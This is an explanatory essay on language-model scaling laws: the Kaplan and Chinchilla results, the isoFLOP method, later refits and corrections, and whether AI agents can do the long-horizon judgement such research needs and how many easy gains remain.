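# Can automated systems do the long-horizon research behind scaling laws, and how many easy gains in machine learning remain by 2030?

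## Scaling laws, isoFLOP curves and the question of automated research

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how well an AI model will perform from its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Developers rely on these formulas because they can usually afford to train their largest models only once. They train many small models, fit a curve to the results, and use the curve to decide how to build the large one.

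The question is whether AI agents can do this kind of research. An agent is a language model that plans, runs tools and acts over many steps without a person directing each one. Agents already find small improvements to training code by changing something, measuring the result and keeping what helps. Scaling-law research seems to require judgement about which experiments to run when each needs a lot of compute, and how far to trust a curve beyond the data behind it. If agents can supply that judgement, they can take over decisions that shape the largest models. Otherwise, their contribution will depend largely on how much progress comes from quick cycles of changing and measuring, and on how many easy improvements remain by 2030.

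### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model predicts the next token in a text, usually a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a training text of 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next, averaged over many positions, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A loss of 2.33 nats corresponds to guessing among about ten equally likely tokens (e^2.33 ≈ 10.3).

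Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and N stands for how many there are. D stands for the number of tokens the model reads in training. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOPs. A simple approximation ties the three together:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues derive the six by counting operations per token. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations as the first step, bringing the total to 6N per token. The shortcut is accurate enough for planning. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8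 billion parameters, and the detailed count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the shortcut.

So a fixed budget forces a trade. Anyone who doubles the size of the model has to halve the number of tokens it reads.

### Power laws and the loss formula

In a power law, one quantity changes by the same factor every time another quantity doubles. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95 for small and large models alike, so long as neither data nor compute held the model back. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, so it is easy to extend past the last data point.

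Power laws also mean steeply diminishing returns. At that rate, halving the loss would take roughly nine thousand times as many parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, used a formula with separate terms for model size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never wholly predictable, so a bigger model or longer training doesn't reduce it. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, which would remain even with perfect training. B/D^b is the loss added by finite training, since the model sees a limited sample of text and takes a limited number of learning steps. The exponents a and b set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

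Their published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these exponents, doubling the model size removes about 21% of the size penalty, and doubling the data removes about 18% of the data penalty.

### How an isoFLOP analysis works

Before a large run, a developer typically knows the budget, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. What it doesn't know is how to divide that budget between a bigger model and more data. An isoFLOP analysis answers this with smaller runs ("iso" means equal, as in runs of equal compute). It goes in this order:

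1. Fix several compute budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs.
2. At each budget, train models of different sizes. Each gets just enough tokens to use up the budget, so D = C/6N.
3. Plot final loss against model size for each budget. Fit a parabola to each curve, with size on a logarithmic scale, and note where its lowest point lies.
4. Plot those best sizes against compute, with both axes logarithmic, and fit a straight line through them.
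5. Extend the line to the budget of the large run and read off the model size. The token count follows from C = 6ND.

The curves in step 3 are U-shaped. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that too small a model underfits, meaning it lacks the capacity to capture the patterns in the text, while too large a model has to stop training after too few tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues found from their nine curves that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.49, and the best token count as compute to the power 0.51. Ten times the compute therefore calls for about three times as many parameters and three times as much data. This contradicted Kaplan and colleagues, who had advised putting most of any extra compute into model size.

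The DeepMind team then extended the line to the compute budget of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that had been trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher's budget, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, was about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets. This analysis and two other ways of fitting the data put the best model size for Gopher's budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. So the team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

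*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that have used the method.

### One budget, worked through

With a budget of 10^21 FLOPs, C = 6ND means the product of parameters and tokens must be about 1.67 × 10^20. The losses below are calculated from the loss formula with the published coefficients, not measured by training the four models.

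| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 333 billion | 0.448 | 0.244 | 2.382 |
| 1 billion | 167 billion | 0.354 | 0.296 | 2.340 |
| 2 billion | 83 billion | 0.280 | 0.360 | 2.329 |
| 4 billion | 42 billion | 0.221 | 0.437 | 2.347 |

Each loss is the floor of 1.69 plus the two penalties, apart from rounding. Going from half a billion parameters to one billion cuts the size penalty by 0.094 and adds 0.052 to the data penalty, so the loss falls. Doubling from two billion to four cuts the size penalty by 0.059 but adds 0.077 to the data penalty, so the loss rises. The formula's minimum is at about 1.8 billion parameters and 91 billion tokens.

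The curve is very flat near its minimum. Between one and four billion parameters, the predicted loss changes by less than 0.02, so the exact size matters little to anyone who only wants a decent model at this budget. By the same formula, a model of the best size could match the four-billion-parameter model's loss with about 17% less compute. But the flatness makes the best size hard to locate, because small errors in the measured losses can change the estimate a lot.

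Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and refitted the same formula. DeepMind's published coefficients fit the points poorly. One cause was rounding, especially of the data exponent. The other was that the original fitting program stopped before reaching the best fit. At 10^21 FLOPs, the corrected coefficients put the minimum loss near 2.8 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, while the published ones give 1.8 billion and 91 billion.

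In the one real test at this budget, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of 2.80 billion parameters and another of 4.74 billion, the size that Kaplan's formula recommended. The smaller model ended with the lower loss. This is evidence against 4.74 billion, but it doesn't show whether 1.8 or 2.8 billion is better, since they didn't train a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

At 10^21 FLOPs, the published and corrected coefficients give optimal model sizes that differ by a factor of one and a half, which hardly matters. Extrapolated to Gopher's budget, they differ by a factor of more than two, with the published coefficients giving about 32 billion parameters and the corrected ones about 72 billion, even though both fits use largely the same training runs. The corrected figure is very close to the size the team chose for Chinchilla based on its other two methods.

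A poor choice of training runs can distort a scaling law as much as a poor fitting method. Czech and colleagues took the isoFLOP data that Meta published for Llama 3, its 2024 family of models, and compared the parabola method with a direct fit of the whole loss formula. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the parabolas overestimated the best token count by about 60%, an error equivalent to 6.5% of the training compute. Much of the overestimate came from curves whose sampled model sizes were not centered on the minimum, or that were too flat to locate it. When Czech and colleagues removed these data, the two methods nearly agreed. Choosing the experiments is therefore a separate problem from fitting the law. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also stresses this, because rival laws can match on all the small runs and diverge at large scale.

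### Two kinds of research decision

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a setup in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that each training run took about five minutes on a single H100, a data-center chip, and that over about two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by about 11%.

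A typical decision in that loop was whether to change a constant in the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters. The agent made the change, waited five minutes and checked the loss. A bad guess wasted only those five minutes. This kind of short-horizon iteration works even for a searcher with fairly poor intuitions, as long as the searcher is fast and persistent.

By contrast, the DeepMind team that trained Chinchilla had to commit as much compute as Gopher had used to a model a quarter of its size, while the field was building ever larger ones. Their evidence was a trend line extrapolated 190-fold, and they couldn't try 700 versions. They acknowledge in their paper that they had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and no tests at intermediate scales. Before that, someone had to decide that the question of how to split compute between model size and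 data deserved over 400 training runs. Both decisions took long-horizon judgement, the ability to choose lines of work and experiments whose worth shows only after many runs or at much larger scale.

An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number formats common in training, so it can perform no more than 3 × 10^17 FLOPs in five minutes. That is a twentieth of the smallest budget in the DeepMind study and about one two-millionth of Gopher's training budget.

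The two kinds of work overlap, though. An isoFLOP study consists of many individual runs, and much of the labour is ordinary iteration, such as launching jobs, catching bugs and tuning learning rates. People disagree about how much of the value comes from the few big choices and how much from the many small ones.

### Three meanings of "long"

Arguments about long-horizon research often go wrong because "long" can mean a long task, slow feedback, or a benefit that is visible only at scale.

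The best-known measurements capture the length of a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon by how long tasks take human experts, regardless of how long the model takes. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that would take an expert eight hours. Long tasks can still provide quick feedback. Moving a large program to another programming language may take an engineer months, yet automatic tests can check each piece within minutes. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration. So a horizon of several months on METR's scale would not by itself mean that a model could do several months of a researcher's job.

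A task with slow feedback may itself be short. Choosing between two research directions can take an afternoon, but it may be a year before anyone knows whether the choice was right. This delay affects how well agents learn such tasks. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success and works best where a program can check success automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, the technique is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. The article followed *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements by adding much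 longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. That result shows weakness where quality is hard to score, not where answers come late. The two problems often occur together in research, but a late answer can still be clear, as Chinchilla's test scores were.

Payoffs that appear only at scale are a harder problem, because fast feedback can then be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it displaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Somebody who had tested only at the easy target would have underestimated the transformer's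 advantage. Small tests can also miss an advantage entirely. Within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, their training recipe and Chinchilla's later one are about equally efficient, and Chinchilla's becomes more efficient only beyond that range. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods hurt small models but help large ones. A loop of five-minute tests would reject such a method on the first try.

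They estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers was worth a factor of about 350 at 2023 compute levels, but the largest transformer in their scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. They too are extrapolating far beyond their data, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a simple, extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. In this model, even if automated research produced a sudden leap in algorithms, it would not deliver arbitrarily large advances until the compute had accumulated. Good judgement could lead to the right method early, but the gain would still depend on having enough compute to use it.

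Progress on one of these does not automatically bring progress on the others. An agent might handle month-long programming tasks but be very bad at predicting which small-scale results will still hold with a thousand times more compute. A model that has read every published scaling study might predict this quite well but lose track of a project after a week.

### What makes a gain easy

Cunningham and Shetty argue that a low-hanging improvement should be defined as whatever the agent can find. People who say that agents pick only the low-hanging fruit often treat ease as a fixed property of each improvement. The 20 changes from autoresearch show why the relative definition is sensible, since Karpathy had tuned the same code by hand and had not found them. The changes weren't deep, and he did not call them groundbreaking. But trying 700 small changes is slow, dull work for a person, and an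 agent can do it in a weekend.

How easy a gain is to find also depends on the searcher's budget. The advice to train a smaller model on more data is simple to understand and takes no new mathematics to follow, but finding it took hundreds of training runs, more than most university groups could afford. Ease also depends on who has already searched. Once an agent has gone through the code and kept the improvements it could find, a second pass by the same agent finds much less, while a person with a different sort of idea may do as well as before. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from text, is hard for agents to improve because feedback is slow and testing whether a change works at scale is expensive. They offer this as a rough sketch, not a measurement.

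The number of easy gains left in machine learning therefore depends on who is looking for them and how much compute they have. It can even rise when a stronger model or a bigger cluster makes new improvements easy to achieve.

There are three views of how agents will affect AI research. One is that progress depends on long-horizon judgement, so agents will speed up the routine work while people keep making the most important choices. Another is that progress comes mostly from short-horizon iteration, so agents can drive it by running large numbers of quick experiments without much long-horizon judgement. The third is that agents will quickly find the gains that are easy for them, then stall until a stronger model can do more or people open up new areas of research.

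## What judgement the first scaling laws required

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, a team mostly at OpenAI, concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.5. Gopher's compute budget was 190 times DeepMind's largest isoFLOP budget. Extrapolating across that gap, an exponent of 0.73 makes the best model 46 times as big, while 0.49 makes it 13 times as big. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, write that the earlier law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Some of the world's largest training runs therefore relied on the wrong exponent for about two years.

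Researchers have since worked out most of what went wrong, so we can ask whether each decision took long-horizon judgement or only routine care.

### The first law

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, traces power laws in machine learning back to a 2001 study of how error falls with more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Choosing that question took long-horizon judgement, because the answer had little value until somebody used it to build a very large model.

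"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" covers models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly trained with one recipe. In that recipe, each update used about half a million tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose over the first 3,000 updates (the warm-up) and then fell smoothly to zero at update 250,000. The paper's measure of model size excludes embedding parameters, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, because models of different depths then fell on a single trend line. Both choices were reasonable, since a shared recipe makes runs comparable and a cleaner trend often means the researcher has found the right variable.

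They also saw that such large batches were inefficient for some of their runs. Their uncorrected exponent was 0.88, and the published 0.73 already includes an adjustment for batch size.

Another warning sign was that, under Kaplan and colleagues' laws, the dataset grows so slowly that at some scale the predicted loss drops below what that much data could support. They put the crossing point at roughly a trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, and wrote that the laws must break down there or earlier. They also conjectured that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in text. Gopher was later trained with two-thirds of that number of FLOPs.

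In hindsight, the contradiction was a clue that data should grow faster with compute. If data grows as the square root of compute, the two predictions fall at almost the same rate and cross only at a much larger scale. Seeing this in 2020 would have taken unusually good judgement, since every trend within the tested range looked straight.

### Three estimates and one large bet

Hoffmann and colleagues re-examined a question that already had a published answer. The largest of their 400-odd models had more than 16 billion parameters. Most of the models they analysed had more than 500 million, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

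They estimated the exponent in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. This gave 0.50. The second method, the isoFLOP analysis, gave 0.49. Third, they fitted the loss formula to the final losses from both sets of runs, which gave 0.46. Repeating the isoFLOP analysis on two other datasets gave 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code.

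The extrapolation was still risky. The team saw that the trend in the best model size curves at high compute, so fits to the lower, middle and upper thirds of the data give different projections. They used a straight line anyway and acknowledged that even smaller models might be better. They then chose the top of their range of 40 to 70 billion parameters for practical reasons of data and computing efficiency.

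Chinchilla then beat Gopher, a model four times its size, on nearly all tasks. It did better on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU and worse on only four of the 62 tasks in BIG-bench, another broad test. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer and stored its parameters more precisely during training. These changes alone clearly helped in a side experiment with 680-million-parameter models, so some of Chinchilla's margin didn't come from the scaling law. But the smaller model also won the head-to-head at 10^21 FLOPs, where both models used the same training setup.

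Using several methods and datasets is good practice that any careful team with enough compute could follow. Deciding to risk a Gopher-sized budget on the result was harder.

### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the high exponent partly to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's runs followed a schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens. After only a few billion tokens, the learning rate is still high, so the model's loss is worse than if the schedule had ended there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short training runs look less effective than they were. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent.

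Porian and colleagues tested this by rebuilding Kaplan's study with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and correcting one thing at a time. In all they analyzed over 900 training runs. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages:

| Procedure | Exponent for best model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
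| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Drop the decay, but tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Because the error shrinks as models grow, it changes the slope of the fitted line as well as shifting it.

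The warm-up has a similar effect. Kaplan's lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which was longer than the best length for an entire training run of the smallest models. These models had to be trained on extra text to get past the warm-up, so the best choice at small budgets seemed to be a tiny model with a lot of data. Once budgets were large enough to avoid this problem, the best token count grew slowly and the best model size grew quickly.

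The fixed batch size also handicapped small models, which got only a few hundred updates. Learning-rate decay lowers the loss but explains little of the disagreement between the papers. Matching the schedule to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and Porian's final experiment reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still attributes Kaplan's error to reading losses in the early, non-converged stages of training, although Porian's final experiment also took losses from partway through its runs.

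In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) explained much of the difference between the two results with algebra. They rewrote Hoffmann's loss formula in terms of Kaplan's parameter count, which excludes embeddings, and simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range of sizes. This gave an exponent of 0.74 with Hoffmann's coefficients and 0.78 with the corrected ones of Besiroglu and colleagues, although both sets imply an exponent near 0.5 when all parameters are counted. By their estimate, embeddings make up half of a model with 20 million parameters and a negligible share of a very large one. They then trained five models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters, and found that excluding embeddings from the count raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74.

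Pearce and Song regard counting as the main cause, but in Porian and colleagues' experiments it explains 0.13 of a total drop of 0.34. Pearce and Song tried to explain the published 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected 0.88, and only Porian's team found the warm-up problem. Their breakdown is more convincing because they ran their experiments at about Kaplan's scale, with roughly a thousand times the compute Pearce and Song used.

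The faulty law also fitted very well, so nobody could have found the mistake by checking the fit. In Porian's reproduction of Kaplan's procedure, the straight line explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size, compared with 99.7% after all the corrections.

All of these faults matter less as models get bigger, so Hoffmann and colleagues avoided most of the damage by training larger models, although nobody identified the problems until 2024. But careful controls can replace a lot of compute. After correcting the faults, Porian and colleagues used runs of at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOPs to predict the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget, which was about 23,000 times larger. Their prediction was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. They knew the answer in advance, and tuning their settings at 20 tokens per parameter might have favoured it, though they checked this and think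 the effect is small. The tuning and the final experiment together used about 1/1,600 of Gopher's compute budget.

So most of the disagreement came from lapses in routine care, such as not counting every operation or not checking that the warm-up was shorter than the run. The checks took little work, but a nearly perfect straight line made it hard to suspect they were needed.

### The error in the third estimate

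Hoffmann's third estimate, 0.46, looks close to the other two. The trouble shows up in the number of tokens per parameter. Under the loss formula, the best model size for a compute budget C is

N = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)) × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

At 10^21 FLOPs the published coefficients work out to 50 tokens per parameter. The first two methods give 20 to 22 for models between one and ten billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues found less heavily rounded coefficients in the source file of the DeepMind paper, and these close only part of the gap:

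| Coefficients | Exponent for best model size | Tokens per parameter at 10^21 FLOPs | Tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.45 | 50 | 93 |
| Less rounded | 0.46 | 34 | 59 |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.51 | 22 | 18 |

The rest of the gap arose because the fitting program stopped early. It did so because the DeepMind team had made the small mistake of averaging the errors over all data points instead of adding them up.

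The original paper's 80% confidence interval for the third method's exponent was suspiciously narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455, compared with 0.462 to 0.534 for the isoFLOP analysis. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow interval would need about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had also noticed that the third method favoured smaller models, and attributed this to the bend in the trend. This was plausible, but the refit shows that the main cause was a bug.

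Luckily, the bug mattered little for Chinchilla. By the corrected formula, a 40-billion-parameter model, the size the third method favoured, would have wasted about 12% of Gopher's budget, while a model of Gopher's size wasted nearly half. Choosing a smaller model than Gopher therefore mattered far more than getting the fit exactly right.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) deliberately introduced four kinds of error into the parameter counts and found that the key results withstood sizable changes. Additive or systematic errors affected the results most. Leaving out embeddings is a systematic error, because it removes a much larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large one's.

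### Which runs and which formula

Later scaling studies often provide too little information for readers to catch such mistakes. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 19 came with analysis code, and 15 didn't explain how they counted parameters or FLOPs. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points behind each law used fewer than 50. Only 13 papers involved training a model with more than two billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far anyone can safely extrapolate a scaling law.

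More runs help less if they are badly chosen. Suppose a team trains every model on exactly 20 tokens per parameter. Size and data then always grow together, so the team can't tell which of them lowered the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's and Kaplan's formulas to runs at fixed ratios, then used them to predict runs at other ratios. Hoffmann's formula had an average R² of 0.78 and Kaplan's had 0.50, where 1 would be perfect. For Hoffmann's formula, the typical errors were about five times what the fit's own uncertainty estimate implied, and for Kaplan's they were more than seven times. In 183 of 900 fits of Kaplan's formula, the fitting program left two of the coefficients practically at their starting values, a failure much like the one behind Hoffmann's third estimate.

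Researchers also had to choose the formula. Unlike Hoffmann's, Kaplan's has no floor, and it lets size and data interact instead of giving each a separate penalty. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must level off eventually, but they saw little reason in their data to include a floor. Pearce and Song generated artificial losses from a formula with a floor and found that a formula without one still fitted those losses well over Kaplan's range.

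A good choice of runs can make up for a poor formula, and to some extent the reverse is true. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines Hoffmann's exponents with a Kaplan-style interaction. When both formulas were fitted to a full grid of model sizes and token counts from one public set of training runs, the new one was only slightly better than Hoffmann's at predicting runs far outside the data. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the error of Hoffmann's formula quadrupled, to about six times that of the new one. Researchers can test formulas on existing data in minutes, so quick iteration works well for that. Deciding to pay for new runs that could distinguish between the formulas is slower and more expensive.

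### What changed after Chinchilla

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which grows with model size, so developers now often train small models on far more data than the rule suggests. In 2024, Porian and colleagues called this practice increasingly common, citing Meta's first two Llama generations and Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral.

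According to the corrected loss formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter. It would take 30% more compute to train, but half as much to process each token in use. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, which a popular model can easily reach, the smaller model would have used less compute overall. This assumes that the formula still holds at five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, which can't be tested with runs that all have about 20 tokens per parameter.

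Kaplan and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a model somewhat smaller than the best size costs little extra to train and is cheaper to use. This became much more important once companies had many users. The change came from asking which useful model would be cheapest over its whole life, a question that no refinement of the original curve would have suggested. Even that question is too narrow if loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, and Porian and colleagues describe predicting large models' abilities from small ones as an open problem.

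### The separate judgements

This history involves at least five kinds of judgement, some of which Meng and colleagues have since tested in agents:

- Choosing the question. This is the clearest case of long-horizon judgement. No small experiment could have shown in advance that the division of compute was worth studying, or that it was worth studying again after Kaplan.
- Choosing the range of sizes, budgets and token ratios. Some of this is standard experimental design, but somebody has to decide whether an expensive run will reveal enough to justify its cost.
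- Choosing the controls. This is mostly routine care, and cheap. It becomes difficult when the results look so good that nobody thinks to check.
- Choosing the functional form. Comparing formulas is quick work. Recognizing that the available data can't separate them is harder.
- Deciding when to trust the extrapolation. Excellent fits and narrow confidence intervals misled both teams at some point, and it took a training run the size of Gopher's to test the answer at full scale.

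## The view that progress depends on long-horizon judgement

People who think that judgement limits AI research more than speed does often have cases like Chinchilla in mind. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Small experiments are poor guides to large ones. Some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and some that fail in a small test would help at scale.
2. Large experiments are scarce. Each one ties up expensive chips for a long time, and AI companies already keep their chips busy.
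3. A new idea has to work with everything else in the training system, so ten small gains found separately may not add up to one large gain.
4. What limits progress is therefore knowing which idea deserves a large experiment. An agent that runs ten times as many small tests mostly adds to the queue.

On this view, even very fast agents would speed up research only modestly until they could choose as well as senior researchers do.

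There are good reasons to expect small tests to mislead. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay drawing on practical experience of training models, explains one. A small model can't learn the whole structure of its data, so building in an assumption about that structure helps. But no such assumption is exactly right, and with enough data and compute a more general design does better. Data filtering may work the same way. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites a finding that filtering improves results at low compute, but that with enough compute, not filtering at all is best.

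### What researchers at the laboratories have said

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies, each as skilled as the original and 30 times as fast. That would be 900 times as much labour, but the researchers thought AI progress would be only about 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint.

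These researchers saw compute as scarce, but they disagreed about whether judgement was. One thought that designing experiments almost optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". If so, the necessary judgement is already fairly common, and an agent with better judgement would add little. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than all the others, which would make choosing the right ones very valuable.

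They disagreed even more about replacing large experiments with small ones. Forethought asked how much faster experiments would go if each ran at a smaller scale wherever possible. One researcher said 5%, another 15 to 20%, and another ten times faster. One also said small tests would miss techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Five people are a tiny sample, and they were discussing a hypothetical company at a time when agents could do little of this work, but their answers show where the disagreement lies.

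More recent statements partly support the view. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says people still have an advantage "for now" in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. One employee describes this advantage as "seeing the bigger picture and thinking beyond the confines of the immediate task". But the company also argues that most progress is incremental, and that taste may be one more skill that models acquire. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), OpenAI's former chief scientist calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. New ideas would matter more in an age of research, but either people or agents could end up choosing among them.

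### How much past progress depended on scale

The best measurements come from Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to identify which algorithmic changes made language-model training more efficient. They started from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component to see how much it contributes. They measured how much compute each version of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach the same loss.

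| Component | Newer version compared with older | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, which keeps the model's internal numbers in a workable range | Before each block instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| Optimizer | AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 times |
| Positional encoding, which marks the order of tokens | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 times |
| Activation function, which lets the model learn more than straight-line relationships | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 times |
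| Learning-rate schedule | Three common schedules | Less than 1.05 times |

These gains are far smaller than 22,000, and they overlap. If their separate effects multiplied, undoing the four changes other than the optimizer would make training 3.55 times less efficient. The team measured a factor of 1.33 when comparing fitted scaling curves and 2.7 when comparing individual training runs.

They then trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers with the four older components at a range of sizes. After tuning the learning rate for each family, they fitted this formula to the best losses:

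L − 1.9 = A × C^(−k)

The 1.9 is the estimated loss floor, and k measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. The value of k was 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for retro transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. So the newer components in modern transformers helped by about the same factor at every scale, while the transformers' advantage over LSTMs grew with compute.

Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. Because the gains multiply, the shares below are calculated from their logarithms.

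| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan's split between size and data | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Changes treated as equally useful at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |

Most of the gain therefore depended on scale. At 10^16 FLOPs, the total might be only about 20 times.

The totals are uncertain, partly because Gundlach and colleagues calculated the Chinchilla gain from a formula and didn't train models to measure it. The total would be 485 if the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller, and nearly 36,000 if it were 25% larger, even with the curves fixed to match the measured losses at 10^16 FLOPs. Transformers and Chinchilla's split account for most of the gain in either case.

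The estimate of the scale-dependent share could also be too low. The last row of the table includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took this figure from earlier studies and assumed it stays constant. Forethought cites higher estimates of 7 times at 10^22 FLOPs, from *Towards Greater Leverage*, and 20 times at 10^20 FLOPs, from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*. In both papers, the gain keeps growing with compute.

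But a gain can grow with scale and still be obvious in a small test. For example, the eightfold gap between LSTMs and transformers appears with only about 10^15 FLOPs of transformer training, which takes roughly a second on an H100. A test that short would have shown that the transformer was the better design, but not how much better it would become. The largest item in the table is therefore weak evidence that recognising a good method takes foresight, though this argument does not extend to inventing the transformer.

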